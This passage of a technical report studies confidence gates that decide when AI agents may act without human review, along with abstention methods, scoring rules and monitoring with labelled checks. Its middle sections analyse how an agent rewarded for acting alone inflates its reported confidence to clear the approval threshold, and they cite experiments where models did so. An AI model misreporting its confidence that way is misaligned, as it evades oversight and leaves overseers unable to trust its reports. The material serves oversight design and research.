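$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, solved 35% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study. To keep the selective risk at 5%, a perfect gate would have to defer at least $(0.65-0.05)/0.95=63\%$ of those tasks. A real gate would have to defer more, because the model's confidence was only slightly better than guessing at identifying its failures.

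### Abstaining from coding tasks

For code, agreement between a model's attempts can be measured by running the programs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, use this in a tool called CodeRefuser:

1. The model writes 64 programs for the task, along with 64 test cases.
2. CodeRefuser discards tests that make many programs crash or give very different outputs, since their inputs may be invalid.
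3. It groups the programs that give identical outputs on the remaining tests.
4. It declines the task if no group is large enough. Another version declines if the outputs vary too much overall.

The second step prevents false disagreement. Given a negative $n$, one correct program for finding the $n$th Fibonacci number might report an error, another might return 0 and a third might never finish.

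CodeRefuser sets its thresholds on tasks with reliable tests. In the main experiments, it was supposed to decline a task if the chance that all three attempts would fail was above 20%. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it met its risk limit while declining 30% of tasks. A gate based on token probability had to decline over 80% to meet the same limit.

The formal guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues also calibrated CodeRefuser on MBPP and tested it on another set of short Python problems, HumanEval. They report no significant decline, but for the version that uses group size, the share of refusals that were justified was lower than when it was calibrated on HumanEval itself. It fell from 72% to 67% with DeepSeek-Coder and from 73% to 41% with Qwen2.5-Coder.

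If most of the programs contain the same bug, they form one large group and CodeRefuser accepts the task. Language models often repeat errors like this. On hard science questions, 48% of GPT-4.1's highly consistent answers were wrong.

In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), before an agent starts work on a bug, a model reads the bug's description and predicts the agent's chance of fixing it. The agent skips the bug if the prediction is below a threshold. Since agents usually overestimate their chance of success, such a threshold should be based on past results.

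A coding agent may also need to recognise that there is nothing to fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. No model left the code alone more than 67% of the time. Telling the agents to either fix the problem or abstain reduced unnecessary edits, but they then also left some broken code unchanged.

### Withdrawing an agent's authority

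A gate allows or blocks one action at a time. Withdrawing authority means closing the gate for all actions, or all actions of a certain type, because evidence from many cases suggests that the agent has got worse. The refund agent needs this after the rule change because its actions are no longer safe at any confidence level. The evidence has to come from outside the gate, for example a drift alarm, customer complaints or labelled checks.

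The shop shouldn't wait until it is certain. Closing the gate when the agent is still working well costs an extra \$360 per 1,000 requests, while leaving it open after the decay costs an extra \$600. If $q$ is the probability that the agent has decayed, closing the gate is cheaper when

$$600q>360(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 37.5%. The shop should therefore close the gate even if decay is somewhat less likely than not.

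Delay is costly too, since the decay adds 48 wrong decisions for every 1,000 requests at the 0.96 threshold.

Raising the confidence threshold can be enough if errors have become more common overall but the most confident actions are still reliable. Gaus and colleagues recommend a cautious fallback when a robot may be facing something new or when nobody can check that the model is still competent.

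### Irreversible actions and poor fallbacks

The right confidence threshold depends on the action. A mistake in a separate copy of some code can be easy to undo, but deleting the only copy of a database may be irreversible. If a wrong deletion is as bad as 100,000 deferrals, the agent should act only when the chance of error is below 1 in 100,000. Confirming such a low error rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 labelled actions without an error. It makes more sense to require human approval for irreversible actions, however confident the agent is.

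Conformal risk control has the same difficulty with rare errors. With 1,000 calibration cases, the gate above can't satisfy a limit below about 0.1%, even if the agent made no mistakes, so under such a limit it would defer everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that limits how often the loss exceeds a certain size, instead of the average loss. This version separates severe errors from minor ones, but it still requires many labelled cases if severe errors must be very rare.

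An average error rate can hide serious errors within an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice after text on a webpage or in an email has changed a high-risk field. Suppose the form has ten fields and the payee is wrong in 5% of payments, while the other fields are always right. The average error rate per field is 0.5%, but one payment in 20 goes to the wrong payee. The paper therefore sets separate limits for different kinds of field.

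The cost formula assumes that every deferral has the same fixed cost, but the fallback can fail. Suppose the shop's staff decide 3% of deferred requests wrongly. A deferral then costs \$1 of staff time plus an average of \$0.60 for errors, so the agent should act alone when its chance of error is below 8%, not 5%. When Gaus and colleagues changed their simulated robot's fallback from waiting safely to driving straight ahead, collisions and costs rose substantially. Waiting can also be unsafe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

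### What organisations allow

Fewer organisations seem willing to let agents change live software without human review, according to surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents allowed some unreviewed changes or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Unreviewed changes depend on automated evaluations, which may not include the agent's confidence.

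The August figure includes the 32% who already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes and the 24% who were working towards allowing them. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents (140 in August), so their results may not reflect a change among organisations in general. In an earlier survey in the same series, reported by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes, so the July figure may have been unusually high. The surveys don't establish why respondents became more cautious, but many had seen automated evaluations miss problems. In August, 61% of those whose organisations test agents or language-model features before release said that at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers within the previous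 year.

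## What happens when an agent benefits from reporting high confidence?

If training rewards an agent both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval, the agent earns the most reward by reporting confidence that is too high. It then passes the confidence threshold for acting alone on tasks that should have gone to a person.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a reward. The Brier score penalises squared error, as does CALIBER's training. If an agent reports confidence $r$ when its true chance of being right is $p$, its expected penalty is $(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $r=p$. If $p=0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

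A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability maximizes the agent's average score, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower on average. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that paying a forecaster \$5 whatever happens is proper but gives no reason to be accurate. Some plausible rules aren't proper. Suppose an agent reports confidence $r$ and loses $1-r$ when right and $r$ when wrong. If its true probability of being right is $p=0.7$, its average loss is $0.7-0.4r$, which is lowest when it reports $r=1$.

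Like CALIBER, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the Brier score with a reward for right answers. If that reward is 1, a calibrated agent with confidence $p$ in its answer earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The reward for right answers doesn't distort the confidence report because it depends only on whether the answer is right.

### Adding a reward for acting alone

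A reward for approval does depend on the report. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, write the agent's payoff, leaving out a constant, as

$$V(r)=-w_C(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R,$$

where $q(r)$ is the chance that the gate approves the action and $R$ is the task reward the agent receives if it does. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and autonomy.

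Suppose the chance of approval equals the report, so $q(r)=r$, and the task reward is 1. The payoff is highest where its slope is zero:

$$-2w_C(r-p)+w_A=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r^*=p+\frac{w_A}{2w_C},$$

up to the maximum report of 1. Some inflation always pays here, because a small exaggeration costs very little calibration while the chance of approval rises in direct proportion.

With a threshold, the agent gains $w_A$ only if its reported confidence reaches it. If the threshold is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 adds a calibration penalty of $0.2^2\,w_C=0.04\,w_C$, so the agent benefits from inflating its confidence when $w_A>0.04\,w_C$. More generally, it benefits from doing so on every task whose true probability is below the threshold by less than $\sqrt{w_A/w_C}$.

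| Autonomy weight ÷ calibration weight | Report when the truth is 0.70 and approval is linear | Tasks inflated to 0.90 when the threshold is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.705 | true probability of 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.90 |

When the agent benefits only if its reported confidence reaches a threshold of 0.90, all the inflated reports are exactly 0.90, because a higher report would worsen calibration further and gain the agent nothing. The overseer can no longer distinguish a 70% chance of success from a 90% chance.

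An overseer who knows the weights can raise the threshold to compensate. For example, if the autonomy weight is 0.04 times the calibration weight, the overseer can approve only actions with at least a 70% chance of success by setting the threshold at 0.90. Agents with a chance of 70% or more then report at least 0.90, and the others report honestly. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a threshold separates the two groups perfectly if the task reward is the same for every task, and that no linear approval rule can. But the threshold can't exceed 1, so this method is hardest to use when safety standards are strict. For a required probability of 95%, it works only if the autonomy weight is at most 0.0025 times the calibration weight.

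### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues define three goals for an agent:

- **Helpfulness:** it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** each confidence report equals the true chance of success.
- **Autonomy:** the gate approves every action.

They prove that an agent can't fully achieve all three if, on some tasks, the most helpful action has a chance of success below the gate's threshold. On such a task, a helpful and calibrated agent reports a number below the threshold, so the gate doesn't approve the action. This part of the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The inflation formula is more informative because it shows which goal the agent compromises under a particular reward.

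An agent can fully achieve any two of the goals if the gate has a sharp threshold. A coding agent might propose the best change, report 70% confidence and wait for approval, which sacrifices autonomy. It might report 90% for the same change and go ahead, which sacrifices calibration. Or, if there is a smaller change that it is 90% sure of, it might make that one instead, which sacrifices helpfulness.

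The model assumes that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer doesn't. It also assumes that the overseer sets the gate in advance, and that every report is eventually scored, even if the gate blocked the action.

"Calibration" here means something stricter than a low expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and 85% on the rest, and reports 90% for all of them. Its ECE is zero, yet it meets a threshold of 0.9 on every task, including those where its chance is 85%. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that the gate is working.

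Detecting inflated confidence requires comparing reports with actual outcomes. The number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of $\Delta$ grows as $1/\Delta^2$. By the formula that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect 20 points of inflation, 600 for 10 points and 2,400 for 5, if false alarms and misses are each limited to 5%. Reports of 100% are easier to check, since a single failure disproves them.

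### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by selecting among a model's answers, without training the model. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming 160 times each, in five sets of 32. A program then picked the answer with the highest payoff from up to 32 candidates in each set. The payoff combined the Brier score, calculated from the known correct answer, with a bonus for clearing the gate. The test covered 540 configurations, combining six candidate counts, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and the five sets of answers.

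The researchers had to measure confidence by token probability. In an earlier version that used stated confidence, 93% of the selected answers had a confidence of 100% and the rest had 95%, whether or not they were right.

With no bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the average Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. Raising the bonus from zero to four times the calibration weight made the loss 41% higher. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, the reports also gathered just above it:

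| How the program picked the answer | Share with confidence from 0.7 to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Took the first answer | 18.6% |
| Chose at random | 19.2% |
| Chose the highest payoff | 65.8% |

All five of the researchers' predictions held for Qwen and for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. One was that inflation would be concentrated on tasks below the threshold. This pattern also appeared when the program chose at random, so it reflects the models' ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks more than the effect of the bonus.

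The program selected answers using the same kind of payoff as the theory, so the experiment mainly confirms that the arithmetic applies to real confidence scores. It doesn't show that a model trained on such a reward would learn to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gives more direct evidence that language models respond to this kind of incentive. In a repeated game where a user decides whether to rely on an agent, a language model greatly inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. On real tasks, the incentive made its confidence less calibrated and less informative.

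### Forecasts that influence decisions

Economists and computer scientists studied similar conflicts before AI agents made them common. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits from overstating the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes deducting that benefit from the forecaster's pay. For an agent, this means subtracting the autonomy reward whenever the gate approves an action.

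The deduction has to be accurate. If it falls short by 0.01 times the calibration weight, the threshold formula still allows up to 10 points of inflation. The right deduction may be unknown if the benefit arose by accident, for example because human raters preferred answers that sounded confident.

Another solution is to give the forecaster a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a forecaster who holds shares in a project has an incentive to recommend the best action. In the shop where a wrong refund decision costs \$20 and deferring to staff costs \$1, the agent could earn 1 point for each decision it makes alone and lose 20 for each wrong one. With a 90% chance of being right, it would lose 1 point on average by deciding alone, so it would have no reason to exaggerate its confidence to clear a 95% threshold. The inflation formula doesn't apply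 here because it assumes that approval never hurts the agent, even when the action fails.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that rewarding accurate forecasts can lead to bad recommendations. Under the Brier score, a forecaster scores higher by recommending an action that is certain to turn out badly than by recommending a better action with an uncertain outcome. They prove that a scoring rule that keeps recommendations honest can give a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but no further details about its possible outcomes.

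Scoring is also difficult when nobody carries out the action. Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters in a market have a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Each score must then be divided by the chosen action's probability. A gate could apply this by carrying out one in 20 blocked actions and counting each of their scores 20 times, but that would be unacceptable for irreversible actions. The agent would also still be rewarded for approval. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random decisions by scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for the result.

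Even a forecaster that cares only about its score can be dishonest if its forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, which may lead readers to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, suppose a forecast of $r$ makes the chance of a run $0.3+0.5r$. The only accurate forecast is 60%, with an average Brier loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 80% and lowers the loss to 0.20, because the outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete to avoid this problem.

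### How far the result reaches

The trilemma applies even if an agent doesn't plan or intend to deceive, because training can move a model towards whichever reports earn the most reward. If approval rises smoothly with confidence, each small increase above the truth increases the reward at first, so gradual training tends to push reports upward. If approval instead depends on a sharp threshold of 0.9, raising a report from 0.70 to 0.75 worsens calibration without making approval more likely. Honest reporting can therefore persist through training unless the reports vary enough to reach 0.9 by chance.

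Adding a gate to a finished model does not by itself create a training incentive to report high confidence. An incentive arises if developers later train the model on a reward that depends on approval, or if the model responds to incentives described in its prompt.

Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence in coding agents, but their estimators received no reward for approval, so the result isn't evidence for the trilemma either. Lovén and colleagues note that the usual ways of training chatbots on human preferences include no calibration score, so those models can become overconfident without any trade-off between calibration and autonomy.

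The theorem also shows only that an agent can't fully maximize all three goals at once. If the autonomy weight is 1% of the calibration weight, only tasks within 10 points of the threshold are affected. An agent that inflates its confidence by that much could still be useful where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Commitment and separate estimates

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up full autonomy. They haven't yet tested either one.

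**Commitment** means deciding in advance which actions the agent may take alone and sending everything else to a person or a more capable system. This preserves helpfulness if whoever receives the task can carry out the best action, but much of that benefit disappears if reviewers approve uncertain cases without checking them. Commitment also assumes that something enforces honest reports. A written rule isn't enough, because the agent would still gain by exaggerating its confidence under the original reward.

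**Separation** uses one model, the actor, to choose an action and another, the critic, to estimate its chance of success. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gains nothing by approving an action. If it blocks an action and there is no fallback, the action's value is lost.

The critic also needs as much information about the actor's chance of success as the actor has. Separating the two removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic can still be wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the separate copies were still overconfident about finished patches. The actor also still benefits from the critic's approval, so its training may favour work that only looks sound.

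Small errors by the critic matter for safety even when they barely change its Brier score. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gate's approval threshold is 0.9, and the critic's estimates are 0.05 too high half the time and 0.05 too low the other half. These errors add only 0.0025 to the average Brier loss, but the gate wrongly approves 2.5% of all tasks, which is a quarter of everything it approves.

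## What does a small number of labelled checks add?

A few hundred labelled checks can reveal errors that don't show up in unlabelled data, such as the refund agent's mistakes after the shop changed its rules. The checks have to come from current cases and include decisions the agent made alone.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose staff check $n$ randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

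$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of this result if the agent is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A single error among 300 checks raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error, so it will usually miss the 1.0% limit even though its true rate is half that.

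### Which decisions to check

A confidence gate produces most of its labels for the wrong requests. Staff decide the deferred requests, so the shop can compare their decisions with what the agent would have done, but it has no such comparison for the requests the agent settled alone. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) simulate the opposite problem, which occurs in lending. A bank learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether the rejected ones would have. They point out that a measured error rate is right on average if the labelled cases are picked purely at random, but can be biased if the model's own decisions determine which cases get labelled.

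After the rule change, the shop's gate still approves 600 of 1,000 requests, and the agent is wrong on 10% of them. It would have been wrong on 28% of the 400 deferred requests. If staff label all 400 and a random 60 of the 600, they find on average 112 errors in the first group and 6 in the second. Simply adding these gives an error rate of 26%. The correct method divides each error by its chance of being checked:

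$$\hat e=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions, $z_i$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that staff check decision $i$. Each error among the approved requests then counts ten times, which gives $(112+60)/1000=17.2\%$, the true figure. To decide whether the gate should stay open, the shop needs only the 10% error rate among approved requests.

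The same formula lets staff check suspicious decisions more often without biasing the estimate. Suppose a second model flags 50 of 1,000 approved decisions. Staff check all 50 and find 20 errors, then check a random 50 of the other 950 and find one. The raw error rate among the checks is 21%, but staff checked only one in 19 unflagged decisions, so the error found there counts 19 times and the estimate is 3.9%. One more unflagged error would raise it to 5.8%, which is a reason not to use nearly all the checks on flagged cases. Weighting cannot correct for decisions that have no chance of being checked.

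Checks also lose their value when the data change. If the shop's last 300 checks include 240 from before the rule change, they contain about 11 errors, or 3.6%, although the agent is now wrong on 10% of approved requests. A monitor can drop old checks or gradually reduce their weight. In Prati and de Faria's version, each new case multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a number $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.99$, a case from 100 cases ago has 37% of the weight of the newest case, and the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 199 cases.

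### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates accuracy from many unlabelled cases and then uses a small labelled sample to correct the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data such as satellite images and protein measurements. For an error rate, the estimate is

$$\hat e_{\text{PP}}=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U}g_j+\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(z_i-\lambda g_i\bigr),$$

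where $U$ is the number of unlabelled cases, $L$ the number of labelled ones, and $g$ a prediction of whether each decision is wrong. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 unchecked refund decisions and flags 6% as wrong. It also judges 300 decisions that staff have checked. It flags 7% of these, but staff found errors in 10%, so the judge's figure is 3 points too low. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated error rate is $6\%+3\%=9\%$.

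If the judge catches 18 of the 30 errors that staff found and wrongly flags 3 correct decisions, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 300 labels alone would give 1.7 points, and it would take about 530 labels to reach 1.3 points without the judge.

The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. If the judge also follows the old refund rules and flags nothing, the formula gives the 10% that staff found. The method does require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same data.

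But poor predictions can add noise. A judge that flagged decisions by coin flip would double the estimate's standard deviation to 3.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data, so useless predictions get little weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased.

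*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the formula in a continuous alarm that receives one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs until the classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor that combined labelled and unlabelled cases raised an alarm at about step 760, the monitor with labels alone raised one at about step 800, and the monitor without labels never raised one. In another version, which used the classifier's own confidence instead of a second model's predictions, the combined and labels-only monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

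The saving was therefore about 30 to 40 labels out of 200. Better predictions help more. When the researchers monitored a small language model as its questions became harder, the alarm came at step 509 on average with a 3-billion-parameter judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is higher than many organisations would accept.

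Hospitals can also get predicted labels from radiologists' written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from these reports and compares them with an imaging model's output. People then review the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, and reviewing only disagreements would miss cases where both models make the same error. Checking a random sample of the agreements too would allow the same kind of correction.

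### Labels that arrive late

Labels can arrive too late to prevent harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when the precision of a mental-health classifier falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but it never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. Tests on the classifier's most important inputs also found no change.

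*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* uses the term "blind period" for the time before labels arrive. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and learns of wrong refunds after 30 days, the rule change causes 1,440 extra wrong decisions before the first relevant label arrives. A quick staff review avoids most of this delay, though staff can also be wrong.

Labels that arrive early may also be unrepresentative. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will probably complain within days, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund may never mention it. An estimate from early labels would then overstate the share of wrong refusals and understate the share of wrong payments.

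Prati and de Faria use temporary estimates for cases whose labels haven't arrived. Their method counts each case using the model's calibrated probabilities, so a decision with an 80% chance of being right counts as 0.8 correct until the true answer replaces it. The bias depends on the calibration error, and the calibration has to use labels that have already arrived. In their tests on real data, the method recovered recall (the share of actual positives that a model catches) in some settings, but only partly corrected precision and F1.

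Monitoring rare cases takes even longer. Suppose 1% of requests are fraudulent, staff check a random 10% of all requests, and each result arrives 500 requests later. By Prati and de Faria's formula, a monitoring window must cover about the last 3,500 requests to have a 95% chance of including even one confirmed fraud. If frauds come in bursts, the window must be longer. In one of their simulations, 58% of windows contained no example of a class that made up about 8% of cases, whereas the formula for evenly spread cases predicted less than 1%.

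### Testing the model with fixed questions

When a provider changes a model, a team can detect the effect by asking the model the same questions before and after the change. The team already knows the answers, so it doesn't have to wait for labels.

Comparing the two total scores wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a paired test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Let $b$ be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If the model is no worse, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, as with a coin flip. The chance of at least $b$ changes for the worse is then

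$$P=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}.$$

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions twice, and its score falls from 800 to 780 because 40 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the model had not really declined, a drop at least this large would occur about 0.7% of the time. Treating the scores as though they came from separate sets of questions would give about 14%, which most people would dismiss as noise.

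Kübler and colleagues tested compressed language models, which are cheaper to run than the originals. On 20,282 questions, one compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 56.87%, compared with 57.15% for the original. The paired test detected this drop of about 0.3 points. If compression had not reduced accuracy, a result at least this extreme would have had a 2.5% probability. Another version's drop of 0.2 points was not statistically significant. The researchers flag a model if any of three versions of the test gives a probability below 5%, so the overall false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations.

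The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change. If a share $f$ changes in either direction, detecting a drop of $\delta$ with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate takes roughly

$$N\approx\frac{f\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With $f=4\%$, a one-point drop takes about 2,500 questions. An unpaired comparison at 80% accuracy would take about 20,000.

Changed answers alone don't show a decline. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong because of tiny numerical differences. Compressing one model switched 8.7% of its answers without lowering its accuracy. Teams can save money by removing questions whose results rarely change. To find these questions, the researchers ran one model ten times with some randomness, then cut a test from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The shorter test kept 86% and 89% of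 the changes caused by two kinds of compression, but its scores no longer represent accuracy on the full test.

### What happened to GPT-4 and Claude

In 2023, many users believed GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on the same questions. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its programs that ran and passed tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%.

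Much of the drop in the programming score came from formatting. The June version put quotation marks around its code, so its replies could not be run as written. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, although the June version had originally scored lower. The formatting change was still a real failure for software that ran GPT-4's replies directly.

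*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, objected that the study checked only whether code ran, not whether it was correct, and that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime. The response added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4's March version almost always answered "prime" and its June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither could really tell which numbers were prime.

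Chen and colleagues later added their own non-prime numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results may differ because the response used only numbers without small factors, whereas the later study included easy cases such as even numbers. The June version also did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the study is weak evidence that it had lost an underlying ability.

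Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, InfoQ reports, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted some outputs. The third, a compiler bug, interfered with the choice of tokens.

These faults were hard to catch with a fixed test because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the misrouted requests had failed 10 percentage points more often than normal, overall accuracy in the worst hour would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Anthropic also said that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. To catch such faults, a test has to run repeatedly on the servers that customers use.

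Coverage was a problem again in 2026. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline before Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. Staff had also missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most of their sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version and to introduce risky changes gradually.

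Customers can run their own tests before adopting an update. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose separate requirements for each kind of risk, such as a 95% pass rate for database code and no security violations. In a small trial with 25 prompts, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a hidden change to the service, though ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. Zero security violations in 25 prompts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 11%.

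### What fixed questions miss

A fixed test can't detect a change in what users ask for. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If its tasks shift from three-quarters easy to three-quarters hard, its success rate falls from 65% to 35%, but its score on the fixed test stays the same.

Running the same questions more often doesn't help. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in an agent's average score into two parts. With $M$ tasks and $R$ attempts at each, the variance is

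$$\frac1M\left(\tau^2+\frac{v}{R}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much success rates differ between tasks and $v$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. More attempts shrink only $v/R$. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what users ask for, and no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative selection.

Stored answers can also become wrong. If the shop tests its agent with refund requests from before the rule change, the agent gets full marks for following the old rules. Random checks of current requests would reveal the problem. Using both kinds of check helps to find the cause. If scores on fixed questions are stable but current decisions are getting worse, the tasks or the correct answers have probably changed, and replacing the model may not help.

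Labels from current cases can also be used to distinguish a change in the mix of cases from a decline in the model. Prati and de Faria track accuracy within each class instead of the overall error rate. When only the class frequencies changed, their monitor raised no extra false alarms, unlike detectors that tracked the error rate.

### Reducing and extending an agent's authority

An organisation can reduce an agent's authority on the basis of label-free signals alone, but require checked outcomes before extending it. Closing the shop's gate is worthwhile if the probability of decay is above 37.5%, so even an unreliable alarm can justify closing it. The agent's confidence is a poor reason to open the gate, because it can stay high after the correct answers have changed, and an agent that gains from acting alone may exaggerate its confidence.

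Suppose staff check 60 of the 600 requests that the agent decides alone each day, and the shop closes the gate if five or more are wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate causes a false alarm about once every 140 days. If the error rate rises to 10%, the checks detect it in 1.4 days on average. They cost \$60 a day, a sixth of what the gate saves when the agent works well.

While the gate is closed, staff decide every request, but the agent can still propose decisions in the background. The shop compares 300 proposals that the gate would have approved with the staff's decisions, which takes half a day. If at most eight are wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, which is low enough that letting the agent act costs less than deferring to staff. An agent with a 2% error rate passes this test 85% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate almost never does. To give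 the same confidence, a test with 60 proposals would have to allow no errors, and the agent with a 2% error rate would pass only 30% of the time.

The table shows the approximate extra cost of three designs, leaving out the cost of the checks.

| Design | Harmful change, no alarm | Harmful change, immediate alarm | Harmless change, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free signals close and reopen the gate | \$600 a day until someone notices | little, unless the gate reopens too early | \$360 a day until the signals return to normal |
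| Checks close and reopen it | \$800 | \$800 | none |
| Either can close it, only checks can reopen it | \$800 | little | \$200 |

The mixed design is cheaper than relying on checks alone if at least one alarm in five is real. This saving depends on getting labels quickly. If each label took 30 days, a false alarm would cost \$10,800, and a milder response, such as raising the confidence threshold, might be better. The mixed design also needs regular checks when there is no alarm, because an agent that reports too much confidence could otherwise keep authority that its performance no longer justifies.

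Extending authority to new cases requires checking those cases specifically. The overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate among the new cases is high, as it is for the 200 extra requests that the shop's gate would approve at a threshold of 0.90. Staff already decide these requests, so the shop has the labels it needs to measure their error rate.

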